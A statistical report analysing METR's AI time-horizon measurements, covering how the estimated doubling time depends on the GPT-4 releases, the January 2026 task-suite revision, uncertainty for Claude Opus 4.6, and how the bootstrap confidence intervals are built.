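GPT-4 is the first release whose horizon depends mainly on the longer tasks. Two versions raised the record in 2023, GPT-4 0314 and GPT-4 1106, which METR names after their release dates of 14 March and 6 November. (The tables above list the second as GPT-4 Turbo.) Each version's effect on the doubling time depends almost entirely on where the fit starts.

By January 2026, METR's trend fits included models up to Claude Opus 4.5. In the hybrid trend from 2019 onward, the average release date was 9 November 2023, three days after GPT-4 1106 came out, so that model had almost no effect on the slope. GPT-4 0314 came out eight months earlier. If the fit starts in 2023, the average date moves to 1 October 2024 and GPT-4 0314 becomes the earliest point. Its leverage rises from 0.08 to 0.49, the highest of any release in the fit. A fit from 2024 onward includes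 neither GPT-4 version.

### The January 2026 revision

When METR replaced its original task suite, TH1, with TH1.1, the models' estimated horizons changed but their release dates did not, so the revision is a natural experiment on how the trend's slope responds to changes in the horizons. The horizon of GPT-4 0314 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of GPT-4 1106 fell from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR reported that the doubling time from 2023 onward fell from 165 days to 131, while the doubling time from 2019 onward stayed at 196 days.

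The doubling time became about 20% shorter, which METR describes as progress being about 20% more rapid, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26%.

For the period from 2023 onward, the TH1 fit uses fourteen frontier releases and the TH1.1 fit uses eleven, because METR had not re-estimated the horizons of Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The eleven shared releases with their old horizons give a doubling time of 164 days, so nearly all of the drop to 131 days comes from the new horizons rather than the three missing releases.

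The table shows how much each release contributes to that drop. Each effect is the change in a release's log horizon multiplied by the release's weight in the slope formula. The effects were calculated for this report from METR's horizons, some of which are rounded to the minute, and the release dates in *AI Doubling Rate*. The same data reproduce METR's published doubling times to within a day.

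| Release | TH1 horizon (minutes) | TH1.1 horizon (minutes) | Change (doublings) | Effect on slope from 2023 (doublings a year) | Effect on slope from 2019 (doublings a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −0.63 | +0.162 | +0.008 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −1.24 | +0.187 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6 | −0.62 | +0.040 | −0.006 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.7 | 11 | −0.77 | +0.036 | −0.009 |
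| o1-preview | 22.0 | 19 | −0.21 | +0.002 | −0.003 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | 29.6 | 20 | −0.57 | −0.005 | −0.010 |
| o1 | 41.1 | 38 | −0.11 | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +0.10 | +0.006 | +0.002 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +0.36 | +0.033 | +0.010 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +0.63 | +0.090 | +0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +0.15 | +0.028 | +0.006 |
| All eleven | | | | +0.58 | +0.02 |

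The two GPT-4 versions account for about 61% of the change in the slope from 2023 onward. The three newest models, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, account for 26%. GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet account for nearly all the rest. If METR had revised only the two GPT-4 versions, the doubling time would have fallen from 164 days to 142. Revising only the three newest models would have brought it to 154 days.

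Most of the apparent speed-up between the two suites comes from lower estimates for models that were already more than two years old. GPT-5's log horizon rose by as much as GPT-4 0314's fell, but the rise had little more than half the effect of the fall, because GPT-5's release date is closer to the average.

METR's estimate of the doubling time from 2024 onward also fell, from 109 days to 89, although that fit includes neither GPT-4 version. GPT-4o and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet are among the earliest models in the fit, and their horizons fell too.

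### Why the longer trend did not move

Three things kept the hybrid trend at 196 days. First, the slope of the longer fit is much harder to change because its release dates are more spread out. Its Sxx, the sum of squared distances from the average date, is almost nine times as large as in the fit from 2023.

GPT-4 1106 also had almost no effect on the slope, because it came out within days of the average release date. Its horizon fell by more than half, the largest change of any release. The trend line is at about 8.9 minutes on that date, far above the revised measurement of 3.6 minutes. This gap makes the trend look less straight, and METR found the hybrid trend slightly less linear than the old one.

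The remaining changes largely cancelled out. The estimated time horizons of the five releases from GPT-4o to o1 all fell, and because these models came out after the average release date, this made the line shallower by 0.03 doublings a year. The estimates for the four newest models rose, which made it steeper by 0.04. GPT-4o's lower estimate flattened the fit from 2019, where it is a fairly late model, but steepened the fit from 2023, where it is an early one.

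The exact match at 196 days is partly luck. The fourteen releases in the hybrid trend give a doubling time of 198 days with their TH1 horizons and 197 days with the new ones. The original TH1 trend used seventeen releases and happened to give almost the same result.

The slope is unchanged, but the suites differ in how the horizon grew from model to model. Between GPT-4 0314 and GPT-4 1106, it grew by more than half on TH1 but hardly grew on TH1.1. The jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 also shrank, from 3.2 doublings to 2.5, although this compares a TH1 horizon with a TH1.1 horizon.

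Time horizons grew little during 2023 and quickly afterwards, so a straight line fitted from 2023 onward fits its earliest point, GPT-4 0314, badly. The model is 1.4 doublings above the TH1.1 line. Removing it shortens the doubling time from 131 days to 104, and the line through the other ten releases gives a horizon of about half a minute for March 2023. On TH1, removing it shortens the doubling time from 165 days to 144. The revision from TH1 to TH1.1 lowered GPT-4 0314's horizon but increased the model's effect on the estimated doubling time, because the rest of the trend moved further away from it.

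### Tasks, software and chance

METR changed the tasks and the testing software at the same time and also reran the models, so any of the three could have contributed to the new horizons.

Of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, 126 are new or altered. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and changed the task definition, the estimated human time or both for another 53. It also removed 15 tasks. Most of the removals and alterations addressed confusing instructions, scoring errors, or tasks that a model could pass without doing the intended work.

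Kwa and colleagues had expected a change of tasks to move every model's horizon in the same direction, but in this revision the horizons of early models fell and those of later models rose. This would happen if the new suite's tasks were harder for AI than the old ones at lengths of a few minutes, but easier at several hours. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it attributes to having no rigid rule for selecting them.

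The new estimates generally lie inside the old confidence intervals, but this is only weakly reassuring because, as METR points out, those intervals describe how much the result might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share many tasks.

METR switched its testing software from Vivaria, which it built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To isolate the effect of the switch, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, and three of those models on the new tasks with both. The table gives the horizons in minutes.

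| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | not run |

On the old tasks, two horizons rose under Inspect and three fell, and the average change was a drop of about 6%. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better under Vivaria. METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts and tools happened to suit them. On the new tasks, the two programs gave nearly the same results. METR concludes that the software accounts for a relatively small share of the revision.

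The cause is clear for o3, since its horizon rose with the new tasks under either program. The change in GPT-4o's horizon is harder to explain. Changing only the program or only the tasks cut it by about a third, but changing both cut it by not much more. The two effects overlap, so there is no unique way to divide the fall between them.

The comparison is cleaner for GPT-4 0314 because METR ran it on the new tasks under Vivaria, before OpenAI withdrew the model. Inspect therefore cannot have caused the 35% fall in its horizon, which must be due to the change in tasks or to chance. GPT-4 1106's horizon fell by 57%, and Inspect could explain part of the difference between the two models. If Inspect lowered GPT-4 1106's horizon by as much as it lowered GPT-4o's on the old tasks, the remaining fall would be about 35%, the same as for GPT-4 0314. But METR did not publish a comparison of GPT-4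 1106 under both programs, and GPT-4o's horizon on the new tasks differed little between them, which makes such a large software effect less likely.

Chance affects a model's measured horizon because the model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was a third longer under Inspect, though its task scores did not differ significantly between the programs. A few changed results can move the horizon that far for a model near the top of the suite.

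However, chance probably matters less than the choice of tasks, because repeated attempts usually have the same result. In their reanalysis of the TH1.1 data from October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model attempted the same task several times, it passed every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. METR's type of success curve would predict about 60% if attempts were independent. Rerunning a model on the same tasks should therefore leave most results unchanged, while new tasks can add successes and failures that repeat on every attempt.

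### How well the tasks fix GPT-4's horizon

On either suite, the horizons of both GPT-4 versions are near the lower end of the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes the size of the revision less surprising.

If a model's success curve is steep where it crosses 50%, a small error in the success rate changes the estimated time horizon only slightly. At the slope implied by METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an error of five percentage points changes the horizon by about 22%. If the curve were a quarter as steep, the same error would change the horizon by a factor of 2.2.

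METR's logistic curve cannot flatten in the middle and steepen again. Nguyen and Fithian replaced it with two models in which difficulty can rise at different rates as tasks take humans longer. Both models use one flexible curve for all the AI systems. The second also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and tasks in the same family to be similarly difficult. For comparison, they used a logistic model with the same steepness for every AI system. In METR's March post, that model had predicted unseen results best among the alternatives METR tried.

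Nguyen and Fithian fitted each model to four fifths of the task families and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every family had been used for testing. Both new models predicted better than the logistic model on all twelve measures. Much of the gain came from six AI systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, from GPT-4 0314 to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new models changed these systems' 50% horizons substantially and moved some outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

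Estimated horizons for models from this period can change a lot with the fitting method. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) refit the TH1.1 data using isotonic regression, which requires only that success never rises as tasks get longer. The horizon of GPT-4 0314 was 3.1 minutes, close to METR's figure, but that of GPT-4 1106 fell to 2.0 minutes. The horizon of o1-preview rose from METR's 19 minutes to 46.5. A flat stretch in the success curve near 50% would produce roughly this pattern, since a slightly better model can cross 50% at the far end of the stretch instead of the near end.

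Even so, the doubling time for Gulyas's eighteen models changed only from 121 days to 130. The biggest shifts were for o1-preview and the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had little effect on the slope because they came out within about a hundred days of the average release date. The earliest point barely moved. A method that shifted the GPT-4 versions as far as it shifted o1-preview would have changed the doubling time much more.

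If the true horizons of both GPT-4 versions were twice METR's estimates, the doubling time on METR's line from 2023 onward would be 153 days instead of 131, and if they were half, it would be 114. Either error would change the line's slope about 70% as much as the move from TH1 to TH1.1 did. The hybrid trend's doubling time would change by little more than a day in either case.

From GPT-4 0314 to Claude Opus 4.5, the TH1.1 horizon rose by 6.5 doublings, 3.1 of them below 30 minutes. Doublings in the flat range take less improvement in ability, so a steady doubling time over the whole rise would mean that ability improved faster in the later period.

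Researchers disagree somewhat about the shape of the curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) also estimates a separate difficulty for each task, but assumes that average difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Moss saw "not too much curvature" in the results and judged the straight line a decent fit, though with wide scatter around it. Nguyen and Fithian's evidence is stronger because they let the line bend and checked the result on tasks outside the fit. Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months is still almost the same as METR's 131 days.

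Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's data. They also calculated an ability score for each AI system, without converting it to human time, and found that the scores matched METR's log horizons almost perfectly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). The scores matched their own corrected horizons less closely. METR fits its logistic curve to results at every task length, so the curve can rank models well by overall ability even when its estimate in minutes is wrong. On this reading, GPT-4's 3.5-minute horizon is a more reliable measure of its ability relative to other models than of the length of task it could complete half the time.

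## The latest frontier releases

The newest releases fix the late end of the trend from 2023 onward, as GPT-4 0314 does the early end. The newest release in METR's January 2026 data is Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025. Its leverage is 0.15 in the hybrid fit from 2019, 0.31 in the fit from 2023, and 0.48 in the fit to the nine releases from 2024 onward. A twofold error in its horizon changes the slope by about 2% in the fit from 2019, 7% in the fit from 2023, and 10% in the fit from 2024.

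The newest models are the hardest to measure. They can do most of the tasks in the suite, so METR has to estimate their horizons from the few they still fail.

### Running out of long tasks

To find the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks that the model nearly always passes and some that it nearly always fails. TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1, but METR had human times for only 5 of them and estimated the length of the other 26 (84%). According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of all tasks in the suite lack a valid measured time.

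Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fitted curve gives it about a 3% chance of completing a 30-hour task, the longest kind in the suite, so the suite contains many tasks that it almost always fails. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.6 and a 37% chance of completing a 30-hour task.

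A shallow curve also makes the estimated horizon more sensitive to small errors in the success rate. A five-point error changes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon by about 22% and Opus 4.6's by about 40%.

The table gives METR's time horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals. The ratio is the upper end of the interval divided by the lower end. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and are converted from hours.

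| Release | TH1 horizon and interval | Ratio | TH1.1 horizon and interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 4.1 | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 3.4 | 60 (32 to 106) | 3.3 |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 3.4 | 121 (74 to 201) | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 4.1 | 214 (117 to 480) | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 11.5 | 320 (170 to 729) | 4.3 |
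| Claude Opus 4.6 | not measured | | about 720 (318 to 3,960) | 12.5 |

The new tasks made the estimate of Opus 4.5's time horizon about as certain as the estimate for GPT-4 0314. But its successor, Opus 4.6, came out less than three months later, with a confidence interval as wide as Opus 4.5's had been on the old tasks.

These wide intervals extend much further above the estimates than below them. The top of Opus 4.6's interval is 5.5 times the estimate, while the bottom is less than half of it. The model's many successes on tasks of an hour or two rule out a very short horizon, but it failed too few long tasks to rule out a very long one. Cotra, who works at METR, writes of the 12-hour estimate, "I don't take the specific number literally". In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (April 2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee suggested that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.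 A month later METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks.

The width of Opus 4.5's interval has a modest effect on the estimated doubling time. Moving the model from one end of its TH1 interval to the other shortens the doubling time since 2023 from 179 days to 148. Doing the same with its TH1.1 interval shortens it from 139 days to 121.

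### Which releases enter the fit

METR counts a release as state of the art if its horizon was longer than that of every earlier model. METR used 17 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1 and 11 of the 14 on TH1.1 under this rule.

Small differences in measured horizon can determine whether a model is included in the trend estimate. On TH1.1, GPT-4 1106 has a horizon of 3.6 minutes, compared with 3.5 minutes for its predecessor. If METR had measured a slightly lower horizon for the newer model, the rule would have excluded it, and the estimated doubling time from 2023 onward would have been 134 days instead of 131.

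The rule also favours overestimates. Suppose two companies release equally good models in the same month, and METR's estimate of each has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. The higher estimate sets the record, and on average it will be about 22% too high. With five equally good models, it will be about 50% too high. A record that is too high then excludes the next models unless they are clearly better. METR tests all models on the same tasks, so they share much of the error and the real excess should be smaller.

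If this excess were constant, it would raise the whole trend line without changing its slope. But it has probably grown, because there are now more close competitors and the newest horizons are less certain. On TH1, four models set successive records between April and August 2025 (o3, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5) with horizons between 94 and 138 minutes, and the differences between them were far smaller than their intervals. A growing excess would make the estimated doubling time slightly too short. Lowering only Opus 4.6's horizon to remove a 22% excess would lengthen the doubling time from 2023 onward by about two days.

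METR does not test every important model, which also affects the fit. In May 2026 METR's results page included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 in its list of recent models without a horizon, and METR told readers there not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models. If METR does not test a model that would have set a record, the series has a gap, and a weaker model released later may count as state of the art.

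### o3 and the models that followed it

OpenAI's o3 was the first release to raise serious doubts about the seven-month doubling trend. In the revised version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues found that o3 was significantly above the trend (p = 0.006), meaning a gap this large would be very unlikely if o3 had followed the trend. But adding o3 shortened the long-run doubling time by only five days.

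The scatter of the earlier releases gives weaker evidence. The eleven releases up to February 2025 are on average about half a doubling away from their trend line, and o3 was 0.97 of a doubling above the line's prediction for its release date. A standard prediction interval, which also accounts for uncertainty in the line, gives a model on the trend roughly a 6% chance of being at least that far above the prediction. By this calculation, o3 alone was suggestive evidence that the trend had changed, and it would have been reasonable to wait for more releases.

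GPT-5 was also about one doubling above the March 2025 trend line, and Claude Opus 4.5 was about one and a half doublings above it. METR tested all three models on many of the same long tasks, so the results are not fully independent, but chance error in any one measurement cannot easily explain three large misses in the same direction.

In the TH1.1 fit from 2023 onward, dropping any one of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 lengthens the doubling time by only three to five days, because the other two support a similar trend. Dropping all three lengthens it from 131 days to 167. Much of the difference between a four-month and a five-and-a-half-month doubling time therefore depends on three models released within eight months of each other, and on the long tasks that determine their horizons.

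### Claude Opus 4.6 as a test case

With Opus 4.6, the record time horizon rose from about five hours to twelve in two and a half months. In January, Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative. Also in March, METR published its note on modelling assumptions, which used Opus 4.6 to test how much the estimated horizon of a model near the top of the task suite's range depends on the analysis.

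The first problem was METR's own mistake of penalising large values of β. Its code chose the h and β that maximised C times the log-likelihood minus β², with C set to 10, rather than the log-likelihood alone. The penalty makes the fitted curve shallower, but the curve still has to match the model's overall success rate, so it pivots around a point near the middle of the task lengths. A strong model's success rate is above 50% at that point, so the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, while the crossing moves to a shorter length for a weak model that is below 50% there. The corrected code sets C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, so Opus 4.6's corrected horizon of 12 hours implies that the old code would have given at most about 15.

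METR then tested the logistic curve itself against about ten alternatives, including curves that allow occasional failures on very easy tasks and methods that assume no particular formula. The results for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%. The logistic model with one β for every AI model, which had predicted unseen results best, gave an estimate of about 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6. This is a good reason to think 12 hours is too high, although 8.4 hours is well inside the published interval.

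The choice of tasks mattered even more. About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public, including all five of the RE-Bench problems that remain in the suite. When METR excluded the public tasks, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from excluding the RE-Bench problems. On four of the five, Opus 4.5's success rates ranged from 0% to 50%, while Opus 4.6's ranged from 86% to 100%.

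This supports a common objection to METR's chart, that a handful of tasks determines where each frontier model appears. *How to game the METR plot* made this argument about 2025 models, whose positions depended on a few tasks between one and four hours long. It also warned that a company could raise its score by training on the topics of those tasks, even unintentionally.

METR largely accepts the first part in its reply. When METR asked, Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench problems. Those problems involve optimising something, such as the speed of a program, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at such work generally. METR therefore thinks the scores are legitimate and that the 40% drop shows how much a few tasks can matter. It also considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty,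 but points out that the confidence intervals already allow for this because METR builds them by resampling the tasks.

That is a fair defence of the interval but a weaker one of the point estimate, which the trend fit uses. The regression does not adjust for the fact that five tasks account for nearly five of the 12 hours.

### Errors in the lengths of the tasks

The published intervals do not account for errors in the task lengths. METR compared repeated human attempts at the same tasks and found that 80% of individual times were within a factor of about 3 of the true length. When METR had estimated a task's length before anyone completed it, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. Most tasks of eight hours or more have only an estimated length.

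Random errors in METR's estimates of task length tend to inflate the longest time horizons, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately those whose length METR overestimated. If a task listed at 20 hours really takes 8, a model that completes it gets credit for 20. Models with shorter horizons are less affected, because METR is as likely to have underestimated the length of tasks near their horizons as to have overestimated it.

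METR tried two ways of estimating the size of this bias. It first capped every task at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. It then used SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), adding extra random error to the task lengths in 200 simulated datasets for each amount of error. METR recorded how much the horizon rose as the error increased, then extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no error. For Opus 4.6, this gave a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, a reduction of 36%. Excluding the public tasks as well gave 5 hours 20 minutes.

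The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction between 0 and 60%. Errors in task length did not substantially change 50% horizons before Opus 4.5. A bias that lengthens only the newest horizons makes the trend line too steep.

The table shows how much these problems affect the doubling time from 2023 onward. The calculation adds Opus 4.6 to the eleven releases in METR's January fit and varies only the horizon of Opus 4.6. It leaves out the other models that METR measured in early 2026.

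| Assumption about Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon (hours) | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected estimate | 12.0 | 124 |
| Penalty on β left in place (at most) | 15.0 | 121 |
| Same β for every model | 8.4 | 127 |
| Lowest alternative curve | 7.8 | 128 |
| Task-length errors removed | 7.6 | 128 |
| Public tasks excluded | 7.2 | 129 |
| Public tasks excluded and task-length errors removed | 5.3 | 132 |
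| Top of the 95% confidence interval | 66 | 109 |

Most of the plausible corrections lengthen the doubling time by three to eight days. The eleven older horizons predate the correction of the penalty. If that correction lowered the horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by the full 20%, the starting doubling time would be about 127 days instead of 124. Opus 4.6 has a leverage of 0.28 in this fit, and eleven other releases also constrain the fitted line. A twofold error in the horizon of GPT-4 0314, which was almost three years old by then, would still change the doubling time more than the same error in Opus 4.6's horizon.

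The exception is the last row, where a horizon of 66 hours would cut the doubling time by 15 days. METR's data cannot exclude a horizon that long because the suite has so few long tasks. However, nearly all the corrections in METR's note point towards a shorter horizon, so the upper part of the interval is less plausible than its width suggests.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis, reached a similar conclusion about the whole series. When it accounted for uncertainty in human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised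 the horizons by 28 to 47%, because METR's averages include only successful attempts and so make difficult tasks look shorter than they are. This bias runs in the opposite direction to the one METR estimated with SIMEX, so the newest horizons could be too high or too low overall.

ErnestScribbler describes a bias that could change the slope but can't be tested with METR's public data. If the people who worked on the harder tasks were more skilled, the listed times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for the easy tasks. METR would then underestimate the newest models' horizons, and the true doubling time would be shorter than its estimate.

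### The November 2026 update

By autumn 2026, the best models had time horizons too long for TH1.1 to measure. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported results on TH2, a new set of harder tasks. They found that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days).

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the additions include more open-ended work and tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite. The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers METR can check. The models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than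 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The November doubling time of 110 days lies between METR's January estimates of 131 days for models from 2023 onward and 89 days for models from 2024 onward. It is also just inside the 2023 estimate's confidence interval of 107 to 161 days. The November figure therefore fits the earlier evidence that horizons have been doubling every three to four and a half months, and does not by itself show a further acceleration. It is 21 days shorter than the 2023 estimate, but the January change of task suite moved that estimate by more than 21 days, so the difference could easily come from the tasks.

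The horizons may not be comparable between the suites. If they had doubled every 110 days from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they would have reached 27 hours around the middle of June 2026 and about 74 hours by the date of the update. A best result of 27 hours in November looks low by comparison, unless the model that achieved it came out months earlier. The new tasks may be harder than their length implies, or the 12-hour estimate may have been too high, as METR's March note suggested. If horizons had grown at the same pace from the SIMEX estimate of 7.6 hours, they would have reached 27 hours in late August.

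A difference in difficulty between the suites would affect all the newest releases at once, which matters when a single line is fitted to the old and new horizons. In the twelve-release fit used for the table above, halving Opus 4.6's horizon lengthens the doubling time from 124 days to 131 days. Halving the horizons of GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 together lengthens it to 143 days.

Within a single suite, the new tasks should make the latest part of the trend line more certain. A horizon of 27 hours on TH1.1 would have been close to the length of its longest task and well above the 16 hours at which METR considers its measurements unreliable. With much longer tasks, METR can again observe where a model starts to fail, and overestimated task lengths should bias the result less for a model that is no longer at the very top of the range.

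Human completion time is a less reliable measure at these lengths, however. METR can rarely pay several people to spend a week or more on the same task, so it will continue to rely on estimated times for the longest tasks. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The time a person needs for such tasks is therefore a poor guide to what the best models still cannot do.

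## How the confidence intervals are built

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with most of its doubling times, such as 171 to 249 days for the 212-day estimate of March 2025. METR computes the interval with a bootstrap, a method that repeats the analysis on random samples drawn from the existing data and measures how much the results vary. The bootstrap is hierarchical because it samples task families, then tasks, then runs (a model's separate attempts at a task).

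### One draw, step by step

Kwa and colleagues take 10,000 samples. For each one, METR's code goes through the same steps:

1. Draw task families at random, with replacement, so that some families appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Draw tasks with replacement within each of those families.
3. Draw runs with replacement within each of those tasks.
4. Recompute the weights that stop large families from dominating.
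5. Refit every model's success curve, which gives a new set of horizons.
6. Refit the trend line to the new horizons, which gives a new doubling time.

The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the 10,000 doubling times. METR said in its January 2026 note that the whole analysis takes around 300,000 logistic fits, most of them for the bootstrap.

An invented suite has four task families: file questions, bug fixes, server set-up and model training. One draw from it contains bug fixes twice, file questions once, model training once and no server set-up. Within bug fixes, the draw includes an easy task three times and leaves out a hard one. One model passed four of its eight original runs on the easy task, but the resampled runs contain six passes. The table shows invented horizons for three models released a year apart.

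| Invented model | Release | Horizon on the full suite | Horizon in this draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Start of year 1 | 2 minutes | 4 minutes |
| B | Start of year 2 | 8 minutes | 16 minutes |
| C | Start of year 3 | 32 minutes | 32 minutes |

The extra bug fixes help A and B, but C already passed them all. On the full suite the horizon doubles every 6 months, but in this draw it doubles every 8 months. If C's horizon had also doubled, to 64 minutes, the doubling time would have stayed at 6 months.

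METR starts by drawing whole families because results tend to be correlated within a family and across repeated runs of the same task. The logistic fit treats all runs as independent, an assumption that Nguyen and Fithian call "certainly wrong", though they add that the success curves could still be right. The assumption would affect the error bars more. If a model's eight runs on each task always had the same result, a textbook formula would count one piece of evidence as eight and give a standard error almost three times too small. Drawing whole families avoids this problem.

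An early version of METR's code left out the fourth step. Kwa and colleagues tested AI models on a few real problems from METR's own software, and one was that the bootstrap "does not reweight runs". A METR programmer fixed it in 20 minutes, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed every attempt. By March 2026, the code recomputed the weights for each sample, according to METR's post on modelling assumptions.

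Drawing at all three levels probably makes the interval slightly too wide. The differences between families already include some chance variation from the tasks and runs inside them, and drawing again at the lower levels counts that variation twice. The effect should be small for runs, because most models either always pass or always fail a given task.

### What stays the same in every draw

Every draw uses the same models, release dates and human time for each task. METR also keeps the logistic success curve and the straight trend line. Only the tasks and runs change, so the interval measures how much the slope might differ with other tasks, but not with other releases. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR describes its intervals in terms of repeating the estimate with "an entirely new set of tasks".

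The January note explains the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 in the same way. In 2.5% of draws, the sampled tasks were hard enough to put the horizon below 1 hour 49 minutes, the interval's lower end. The note reports having "no idea" whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours (METR).

Nguyen and Fithian formalize this by treating the tasks as random draws from a wider population of tasks and the AI systems as fixed. A system's horizon is then the task length at which it would succeed half the time across that population. Their statistical model doesn't use release dates, which only determine where the estimated horizons go on a chart. The uncertainty in the horizons therefore comes from the tasks, and whether exponential growth would continue with other releases is a separate question.

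Because the list of models is fixed, the intervals also leave out uncertainty about which models belong in the trend. For example, GPT-4 1106 scored only slightly higher than its predecessor on TH1.1, so the older model should score higher in nearly half of the draws, but the newer one stays in the fit in every draw.

The bootstrap also assumes that the suite is a random sample of the tasks METR wants to measure, but METR chose its tasks by judgement. Its change of suite in January 2026 gives a rough test of how much that matters. For models from 2023 onward, the confidence intervals for the doubling time were 129 to 211 days on TH1 and 107 to 161 days on TH1.1. Intervals this wide imply that estimates from two unrelated suites would typically differ by about 0.4 doublings a year. The actual difference was 0.58, even though these suites should have agreed more closely than unrelated ones,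 since METR carried over 155 of the 170 original tasks, 102 of them unchanged. METR's choice of tasks therefore seems to add uncertainty that its intervals don't include.

The confidence intervals also treat the scoring method as fixed. Some tasks have a continuous score, which METR converts to a pass or fail using a threshold based on human performance. When Kwa and colleagues used the continuous scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours, above the top of its published interval of 28 to 94 minutes. They think this overstates the horizon, because scoring 0.5 on average is easier than matching human performance half the time. They also expect continuous scoring to make the trend too steep, since longer tasks are more likely to have continuous scores. Using a threshold is reasonable, but the interval doesn't include uncertainty about that choice.

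### Errors that models share

METR trusts the slope more than any single horizon because a sample of easy tasks should lengthen all the horizons together, which changes the slope less. This holds to the extent that the same tasks are easy for different models.

Kwa and colleagues calculated how much better or worse each model did on each task than expected from its horizon. These differences had an average correlation of about 0.4 between pairs of models. If the errors in two models' horizons are equally correlated, the uncertainty in the gap between the horizons is only about a fifth smaller than if the errors were independent. That agrees with METR's January note, which describes the error bars for comparisons between models as "a bit smaller".

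In the March 2025 fit, the protection almost disappears between the earliest and latest models because their horizons depend on different tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed every SWAA task, so drawing easy SWAA tasks lengthens only the early models' horizons and makes the trend line shallower. Drawing easy HCAST tasks has the opposite effect.

The table compares METR's published interval with the intervals that different patterns of error would produce. The calculation uses the eleven releases in the March 2025 fit and gives every horizon a standard error of half a doubling, so each 95% interval runs from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate.

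| Pattern of errors | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|
| All eleven horizons share one error | 0% |
| All eleven errors are independent | 5% |
| The three early models share one error and the eight later models share another | 9% |
| METR's published interval | about 10% |

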